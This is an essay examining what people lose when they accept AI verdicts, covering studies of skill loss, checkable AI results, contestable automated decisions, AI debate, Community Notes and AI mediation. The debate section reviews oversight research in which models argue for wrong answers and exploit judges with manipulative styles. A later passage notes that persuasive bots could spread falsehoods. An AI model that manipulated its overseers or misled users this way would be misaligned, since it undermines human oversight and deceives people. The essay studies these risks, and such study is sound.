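Mill thought that a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if people do not discuss it fully and often. People who hold it can't answer even a weak objection, and in time they forget both what it means and why they hold it. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely professed that the poor are blessed and that people should not judge one another, but in practice followed the customs of their nation and class.

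The reply about doctors works fairly well here. Anna could not work out a surgeon's opinion for herself either, and everyone knows the grounds for only a small part of what they believe. Holding the boiling point of nitrogen as what Mill called a "dead dogma" harms nobody. He was mainly concerned with religion, morals and politics, where beliefs are supposed to shape how people live.

But knowing the grounds for an answer also helps people tell when it no longer holds. If the operation would fail because of the father's weak heart, someone who knows this will ask again when a new drug strengthens it. Anna knows only the verdict, so she has no reason to ask again. She could ask the model every week, or ask it what changes to look out for, so a perfect model that was always available would remove much of this disadvantage. She would still be worse off whenever she could not reach the model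 or did not think of the right question.

### What people learn when an AI supplies the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a model that is always right. The researchers gave people 12 fraction problems and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-5. They had supplied the assistant with the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in a control group that had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

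This first comparison probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, screened participants with an unassisted test at the start instead. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

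How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61% of those with an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers, but the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

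The effect may last for weeks. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster But There's a Catch*.

These participants were learning a skill or a school subject. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) studied how people learn about public controversies. The researchers asked 194 people to research a statement such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms", using either a search engine or a chatbot. Participants listed arguments for and against the statement before and after their research, and explained their own opinion. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 arguments and search users 2.58. For reasoning, the chatbot users'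 explanations scored 2.82 out of 4 and the search users' 2.85. Neither difference was significant, although chatbot users spent about eight minutes researching and search users five and a half.

This result does not contradict the fraction experiments, because participants were gathering arguments on both sides, not getting a verdict. They also wrote their answers immediately, about subjects many of them probably already knew. In a longer comparison, *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries switched off. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points on the final test and the Google group 12.86, a gap that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.069).

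Other evidence favours AI. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which mostly found that students who used language models gained knowledge and skills. The effects on students' independence were smaller and more fragile. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids, involving 955 students in total. The aids raised scores on theoretical knowledge tests by about half a standard deviation, a substantial gain. But the trials differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit, and the review rates the evidence as very uncertain.

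The studies may disagree partly because the AI served different purposes. A learning aid is meant to make students think, whereas the people who did worst with fractions had used the assistant to avoid thinking. The studies also used different tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends testing people without AI, after a delay, and on problems unlike those they practised, since good immediate results may not last. On present evidence, people who take answers from an AI practise less and so develop less skill, even if every answer is correct. The studies give little reason to think that asking it for explanations does the same damage.

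### Noticing when the verdicts go wrong

Anna might not mind losing a skill if the model will always be available and right. But she can't tell from the verdicts alone that she has such a model, because one that was right until today and will be wrong tomorrow would have given her the same answers. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, calls chatbots moving targets because their developers may retrain or adjust them between conversations.

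Suppose an update makes a previously perfect model wrong on 5% of questions. Anna checks one verdict in 50 and recognises every mistake she checks. She will catch one mistake per 1,000 verdicts on average (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001), and will have accepted about 49 other mistakes before she catches the first. If her ability has declined so that she recognises only half the mistakes she checks, she will catch one per 2,000 verdicts.

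Programmers need this ability when they review code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks using a programming library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The widest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding what is wrong with code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

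They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| What the developers did | Number of developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
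| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Two developers took all their code from the AI and still did very well on the quiz. They spent a few more minutes than the fastest group and used the extra time to ask how the code worked. The groups are far too small for exact comparisons, and better programmers may have asked better questions.

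Patients mostly can't tell when a surgeon's judgement begins to fail, so they rely on other surgeons and on hospitals that compare death rates. Similarly, not every user has to be able to check a model. If a million people each ask it one question a day and check as often as Anna does, they will catch about 1,000 mistakes a day. This protects everyone else only if people can report the mistakes and somebody acts on the reports. A society also needs some people who have practised enough to recognise a mistake, and they cannot get that practice by accepting verdicts.

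Magnus argues that the comparison with doctors and encyclopedias fails at an earlier step, because people's usual ways of judging a source don't work on chatbots. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so style is a clue to expertise, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority at all, because it models only how people talk and has no concern for truth.

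The point about style is good and explains why a fluent answer deserves no extra trust, but the argument about authority goes too far. Thermometers have no concern for truth either, and people rely on them because others have checked their readings. Magnus accepts this for simple machines, such as a shop's website that lists a product as out of stock. A long record of correct answers that somebody keeps checking would be a good reason to believe a chatbot too.

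### Giving reasons to somebody else

Anna can tell Daniel what the model answered, and that will settle the matter if he trusts the model as much as she does. Otherwise, she has nothing else to offer. The Swiss students who won over unanimous opponents in the puzzle experiments could explain why their answer was right, and an explanation can persuade people who have no particular trust in the person giving it.

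Even an answer that says more than the verdict may leave people with little to pass on. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes seven experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an AI's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. The researchers attribute this to the summary sparing people the work of finding and combining sources. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people then read advice that the participants had written. Without knowing where it came from, they found the advice based on AI less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

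"My doctor told me" is usually enough to satisfy a relative without further reasons, though, because most people trust the training and licensing behind a doctor's opinion. A model's verdict could also be enough if everybody trusted the model, so Anna's lack of reasons is a problem only because Daniel does not share her trust. People often disagree about whether to trust a model, as the partisan split over Grok's fact-checks showed.

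### Objecting to a decision that binds

The comparison with doctors and encyclopedias is weakest when people have to obey the verdict. A patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon advises, and an encyclopedia can't make anyone do anything. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His point is that being correct does not by itself give someone the right to rule.

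Suppose a health insurer uses the always-right model and refuses to pay for the operation because it would not lengthen the father's life. The verdict is true, but he can still object that the insurer asked the wrong question, because he wanted the operation to relieve his pain. Even when an answer is correct, people can dispute the choice of question and the decision about what should follow from the answer.

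People value a hearing even when it cannot change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the target was final, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke before considered the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards, then those who never spoke. This supports giving people a hearing, but an organisation could also use pointless hearings to make people accept bad decisions.

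Objections to real systems also correct errors. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article on automated judging, Cox (2026) describes how an algorithm halved Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance without accounting for one of her health conditions, a mistake that came to light only through a lawsuit.

The law gives people some rights of this kind. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If an organisation relies on a contract or a person's consent to make such a decision, that person can demand human involvement, give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision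 if a lender draws strongly on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate more decisions but keeps the right to contest them.

The United States has no general equivalent, although older rules on fair procedure still apply to government agencies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. None of these rights helps someone who has lost an argument because a friend believed a chatbot. A chatbot's answer has no legal force, and the loser can keep arguing.

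People can also agree in advance to give up most of their right to object. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch, it handled only construction disputes in which both sides agreed to use it and to have the case decided on written documents. The system drafted a decision, and a human arbitrator reviewed it, made any changes and issued the final award.

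Consent answers much of Estlund's question, since the parties themselves made the arbitrator boss. But it also makes the review before the award more important, because American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, and generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. How well the human reviewer protects the parties depends on whether the reviewer would notice a mistake in a well-written draft. According to Cox, legal scholars have raised doubts about this because people tend to defer to machines and lose their own skills as they rely on them.

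### Answers that anyone can check

Much less is lost through delegation when others can check the answer without trusting whoever gave it. If a model's verdict is that 8,051 is not a prime number, Anna has to trust the model or do some tedious work. If the verdict includes the factorisation 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can multiply the two numbers and be sure.

Two results from late 2026 had this property. The first was a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof in early November, on the third day of running its AI system. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program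 that checks proofs.

To use a proof checker, someone writes the theorem and its proof in an unambiguous formal language. The checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a famous mathematician, a student or a model wrote the proof, or on how confident they were. People still have to trust the checker, but its core is a small program that experts can inspect, and it is the same for every proof. They also have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass.

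A certificate establishes that a theorem is true without helping anybody see why, so mathematicians can be in Anna's position for a while, with a correct answer that they do not understand. But Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. They could do so because the AI had given them the whole argument and not just a verdict.

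The second case concerned a years-long suspicion about widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing data. The standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explaining their origin, and some people feared that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that a Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

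Nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic to accept this. Anyone with the right knowledge could run the generator and see whether the same numbers came out, and a false explanation would have had practically no chance of producing such long numbers by accident. This check established the origin of the seeds. The finding also makes a planted weakness much less plausible, but people can still dispute the further conclusion that the agency probably did not plant one.

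Most people can't read a Lean proof or run the generator, so they still rely on others. But they can rely on anyone who cares to check, including rivals of the company that built the model, so the challenge remains decentralised even though a machine found the answer. Mill would probably have been content with this too. He exempted mathematics from his complaint about dead dogma because there "all the argument is on one side". On subjects where people can reasonably differ, he thought, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of conflicting reasons, which a proof checker can't weigh.

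### When there may be no error to correct

In a slightly different version of the family's problem, the operation would give the father three more months, most of them in hospital. Anna and Daniel both accept this, but Anna thinks their father should have the operation and Daniel thinks he should spend his last weeks at home. Calling a model always right about this question assumes that the question has a right answer.

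Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, a model could in principle report them. If they don't, a verdict can be right only by the standard of somebody's values, such as what the father would want after thinking it over. Either way, the family can make mistakes that argument may correct. One of them may have misunderstood what the hospital offers, or may be applying a principle they would reject in their own case.

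Even if there is a right answer, accepting it from someone else may not be enough. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines a woman who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend, and accepts the friend's word that it is. Hills argues that the woman may know that it is wrong but doesn't understand why, so she is poorly placed to do the right thing for the right reasons or to judge the next case. This makes Mill's complaint more serious for moral questions, since few people think it a moral failing to take a surgeon's word about surgery. But the objection is not decisive, because it is better for someone who would otherwise do serious harm to accept good advice they don't understand.

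Political decisions raise a further difficulty, because people who will never agree have to live under the same rules. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that careful and well-meaning people will keep disagreeing about values, partly because the evidence is complex and their experiences of life differ. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), treats this disagreement as a reason to decide by majority vote, which gives each person's view equal weight. On that view, a vote has this advantage over any verdict, even if it is no more likely to find the truth. But majorities can treat minorities unjustly, and equal votes do not make that acceptable. Public argument matters here partly because it lets people who are outvoted make the majority hear how a decision will harm them.

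Disputes about the meaning of a rule lie in between. A court can plainly err by misreading a statute or overlooking an earlier ruling. In a hard case, though, existing law may not settle the question, and the court's decision partly creates the answer.

Cox invents such a case, in which a driverless car is out of control and heading for a crowd. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and steers it away, knowing it will hit a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues. Under one theory of what judges ought to do, Turner owes damages for using Primo's body as a mere means of saving others. Under another, Turner owes nothing, because acting to protect the public is a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally plausible, and both imply that a wrong ruling would be a serious injustice.

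Cox uses the case against both sides of the debate about automated judging. Cox's judge might sensibly toss a coin, but should not admit it in the written opinion, since neither theory treats the case as a toss-up. The published reasons would then not be what decided the case, which is a problem for the many opponents of machine judges who argue that only a human can give the real reasons for a decision.

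This shows that a judge's written reasons may be a poor guide to what went on in the judge's mind. But the reasons can still meet most of the parties' needs. Primo's lawyers can attack them on appeal, and later courts can apply or reject them, whether or not a coin was involved. The same would be true of reasons a model wrote, provided somebody had the power to reverse the decision when the reasons failed.

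Supporters of machine judges often argue that people have a right to the better decision, not to a human one. Cox replies that this is little comfort when nobody is sure what "better" means. Designers are tempted to build in the most plausible theory, which can be a mistake even if they pick well. Suppose they are 90% confident in a theory on which the defendant should win and a ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one on which a ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. If the minor mistake does 1 unit of harm and the disaster does 20, ruling for the plaintiff has an expected harm of 0.9 (0.9 × 1) and ruling for the defendant has one of 2 (0.1 × 20). Ruling for the plaintiff is therefore the safer choice, but a machine that followed only the likelier theory would always rule for the defendant.

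The calculation requires a common scale for the two theories' mistakes, and Cox warns that one may not exist. The criticism also applies mainly to machines with a single fixed objective. Cox accepts that newer machines can be designed to allow for uncertainty about their goals, act cautiously and ask people questions. Human judges can also stick stubbornly to one theory.

Cox asks how many cases people should try to settle at once, rather than whether humans or machines decide better. A driver has no time to deliberate, so a general rule such as not swerving for squirrels is sensible, even if it works badly when the animal is a kangaroo. Courts exist partly to handle cases that a general rule fits badly. A litigant may point out a fact that nobody considered when choosing the rule, and that fact may change people's minds about the rule as well as the case. If a model's developers have already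 settled how it will weigh such cases, the litigant can still mention the fact, but may have nobody to persuade that the rule should change.

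## Ways of using models that keep disputes open to challenge

People can use a model in a dispute without making it the judge. Two models can argue opposite sides while a person decides between them. Models can write corrections that people approve or reject, or draft a joint statement for the disputants to criticise. People can also consult a model as one source among several before they make up their minds. Whoever designs each arrangement determines whether a participant who sees a mistake can change the outcome.

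### Two advisers who disagree

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems should argue for different answers to a question while a human judge decides which is right. They wanted to help people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

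Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model assigned to argue for one answer whether or not it is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments of this kind, with 507 human judgements in all. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

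Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups ended only about nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, that gap could also be chance.

The comparison is clearer in an earlier experiment on Covid-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. GPT-4o played every adviser, cited sources and answered participants' questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser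 fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The individual sessions suggest why. When a single adviser argued against a participant's answer, the participant abandoned a correct answer about half the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 75% of the time. So good arguments were more persuasive than bad ones, but there was no second adviser to contradict one who was wrong. Participants with mainstream views moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics also did slightly better with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

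In both experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes asking one model look worse than it usually is. In the study of obscure technologies, the researchers also had five commercial models choose between the statements without reading a debate. The models were right 85% to 93% of the time, so anyone who accepted their answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate is more useful when nobody can tell whether a model is reliable, or when its developer may have slanted its answers. Even then, two copies of the same model may both miss the same important objection.

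Combining the answers of several human judges improved the results. The researchers reanalysed answers they already had, pooling them into group votes that gave more weight to confident participants. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority vote. The weighting probably helped because confident answers were more often right. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% of all answers.

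Some participants also discussed the debate in groups of two to four, which left their accuracy almost unchanged at about 62%. Discussion had improved answers in many of the puzzle experiments, but the participants here had already read the arguments for both sides, so they may have had little to add.

Using a model as the judge would make debate cheaper, but it would remove the person who can object. Reading debates also seldom improved the models' verdicts. When the researchers had not told the models what to believe, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. No other model's accuracy changed significantly. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave in to the other two more often than a copy that alone had a wrong answer (25.8% versus 17.7%). The pattern reversed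 in panels of different models.

Human judges have biases that a debater can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument drew people towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

How much a judge can contribute depends on the format. Judges in the Covid-19 study could question the debaters in each round, whereas those in the technology study read a finished transcript. In both, the researchers had reduced the dispute to two possible answers, so a judge who thought the question was badly framed still had to choose one.

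### Corrections that opponents have to agree on

Community Notes on X involves far more people than an AI debate and does not fix the possible answers in advance. Volunteers rate one another's proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. New volunteers can only rate notes at first, and earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome.

When the programme began in 2021, a note appeared under a post if a large enough majority found it helpful. Raters tended to support notes from their own political side, so in February 2022 the company, then called Twitter, replaced the majority rule with a formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the formula, which predicts each rating as follows:

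rating = m + g + h + v × s

Here m is the average of all ratings, g is how generous the rater usually is, h is the note's helpfulness score, v is the rater's viewpoint, and s is the note's slant. The system receives no information about which party a rater supports. It estimates all these numbers by finding the values that best fit the ratings.

Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of 1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. If only the larger group likes a note, 90% of its ratings are favourable. But a slant of 0.5 fully explains these ratings, because 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness score is therefore 0. If both groups like a note, slant cannot explain the ratings, and the score is 0.5. Under the 2022 version of the formula, a note appeared if it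 scored at least 0.40. Under the earlier majority rule, 84% favourable ratings were enough, so the one-sided note would have appeared too. (The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero, which particularly affects notes with few ratings.)

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after this change. Volunteers' ratings became less cleanly divided into two partisan camps, even among people who took part in both periods, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest that a negative rating may be the easiest way to earn the right to write notes, since one obvious flaw can justify it. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other things on the platform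 also changed during those months, so the new formula may not have caused all of these effects.

Community Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts once they appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews randomised tests in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. Another study it reviews found that reposts fell by nearly half, but that notes took an average of 15 hours to appear. By then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it shrinks the total audience by only 10%.

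Ordinary argument is much faster. The same review describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts drew debunking replies within two hours, whereas notes took about 24 hours. So the challenge usually comes early, and the delay comes from getting opponents to agree on a correction.

Most notes never get that agreement. Only 10% of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues studied ever appeared under a post, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, leaving about 7% of the total on display. Once a note appears, it attracts many more ratings, which tend to depend on whether the rater's views resemble the writer's. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were especially likely to disappear. Some of the late objections may have been correct, but the pattern suggests many were partisan. The review also cites a report that 74%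 of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election never reached the public.

A small number of volunteers also have a large influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are the most partisan. When they reran X's published formula without the ten most active of about 1.3 million people, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had been on display no longer qualified.

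That is only 3% of the notes, but it means the outcome of some disputes depends on whether one particular enthusiast took part. It doesn't prove that these ten people approved anything they shouldn't have, since a note that barely qualifies can fail when it loses a single favourable rating.

### When models write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose Community Notes, while people continue to rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by X's own engineers, reports that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. The busiest system, the company's own Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved in June 2026, and used only 22% of all ratings.

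The Community Writer begins with posts that users have asked about or flagged. A program predicts which of these are likely to get an approved note, and two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes. Other models then reject drafts that seem unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to win approval. The system submits the remaining notes, checks their ratings every minute and deletes any it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. An early objection can therefore get a bad note removed quickly, but three mistaken raters might also get a good one removed.

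Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Volunteer raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, although the advantage was much smaller on the right. Raters credited the AI's notes with more neutral language and better sources.

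Even so, only 13.1% of the AI's notes reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. This was probably mainly because the AI could not write about a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. Their advantage was smallest, or absent, on posts about AI-generated content, which is also hard for chatbots to check. All these results measure how helpful raters found the notes, which may differ from how accurate the notes were.

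Human raters have caught some obvious mistakes. CJR found AI drafts that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term as president, and the raters kept them from appearing.

But people now have less influence over which corrections they vote on. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that in September 2026 six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes that raters approved. The programme was originally meant to stop the company from deciding what counted as misinformation, and DiResta argues that X has taken back much of that power. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that the Community Writer follows the same rules as any other AI writer and uses only the public connection. But DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay to use Grok or search X, while the company's engineers can do both for free. In June the six accounts generated about 240,000 drafts to get some 3,600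 approved notes, and few volunteers could afford to generate that many.

X also trained one of its two writing models on notes that people had found helpful. This makes sense for getting notes approved, but it could also mean that the system seldom drafts corrections that are true but unpopular with one side. People can still write such corrections themselves, and 30% of the posts with an approved note had no AI proposal.

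On another 42% of these posts, only AI systems had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and felt no need to write their own. But perhaps no volunteer would have written a note on some of these posts, and on others, somebody who knew more may have seen that a note already existed and moved on. The Community Writer submitted first on 60% of the posts where other writers also proposed notes.

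More drafts have not solved the shortage of ratings. DiResta reports that 88% of notes still have too few ratings for a decision, and that this share has barely changed in three years.

### A mediator that redrafts after criticism

Raters of an ordinary note can approve or reject it, but they cannot change its wording. AI mediation gives them that opportunity. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal Science in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how people might reach agreement through free and fair discussion. It works as follows:

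1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose one.
4. The members criticise the chosen draft in writing.
5. The system uses their criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members say which they prefer.

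The study's 5,734 participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, so the study does not show that the machine could outperform a professional. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process. The revised statements reflected the majority's view but also included points that dissenters had raised, so objections did affect the result.

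The system searches for a statement that people will endorse, but it does not check facts. If all five members of a group mistake a new video for an old one, they may endorse a statement that repeats the error. A model also words each objection, although the members can reject the result.

X has tried redrafting on a much larger scale, in disputes already under way. In February 2026 it introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions from the first three months, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. Notes generally became more helpful as people commented on them, though not with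 every revision. They improved most after suggestions that challenged the main claim of the previous draft, particularly those from more active volunteers.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people can correct a model's account by arguing with it. But the analysis of which suggestions helped most covers only 285 revisions, and it cannot rule out that people made their best suggestions on notes that were easy to improve. Collaborative notes also reached the public less often than notes by people or AI alone, apparently because too few volunteers took part. Most collaborative notes were on posts that had attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

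The model decides whether to include each suggestion, and the system sets a very high bar for changing a note that raters have already approved, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. A volunteer whose suggestion is left out can still rate the note unhelpful or write a separate one, which members of a Habermas Machine group cannot do.

AI can also criticise notes that people write. De and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri found that argumentative feedback from an AI could be the most effective kind for improving these notes. This reverses the roles in collaborative notes and leaves a person in charge of the wording.

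The main criticism of AI mediation is political. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that research on AI mediation treats citizens as detached individuals who reason their way to agreement. People usually take part in politics as members of unions, churches, parties and movements, which have conflicting interests and compete for power. They compromise partly because they expect to deal with one another again, and because the losers might win next time. The members of a temporary group have no such relationship, and may have no power to get anyone to act on the statement they agree on.

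The essay illustrates the alternative with a ten-year dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. Objectors changed a rule that would help decide who lived, which is much more influence than getting a sentence into a joint statement. Not everyone liked the final rule, but most of those involved could accept it.

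This is a good reason not to treat a mediated statement as a political settlement. It applies less when a few people only want to know what they agree on. Ten years is also too long for most disputes. The essay calls the Habermas Machine new and potentially important, and concedes that it exaggerates the contrast between the two approaches to make its argument clear.

### One voice among several

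A model can also join a discussion without running it. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this over three rounds with 1,265 people in the United States around the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated how far they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, and gave a reason. Some then saw responses from three other people, while others saw responses from two people and a bot. After revising their answers, participants saw six responses and chose three of the respondents to follow in the next round.

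On a five-point scale, people with a bot in their network moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for the rest. About 70% of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. They also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs. On a scale where 0 is completely accurate and 4 is completely wrong, the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the other group. (These figures leave out the most accurate source each person followed, so the bot did not improve the average simply by being included.)

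The bot had a great advantage because the researchers had told it which statements were true. It also tailored its message to each person's likely taste in news sources and style of argument. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate and persuasive source can improve a network, but not that an ordinary chatbot would be accurate enough to do so. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot built the same way could spread falsehoods, which seems likely given how well GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories.

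Participants could ignore the bot or stop following it, but they could not reply to it. If the researchers had labelled a true statement as false, everyone's bot would have argued against it, and nobody could have corrected the researchers. Local aggregators would reduce this risk by drawing on different groups, but only if they learned from what those groups said.

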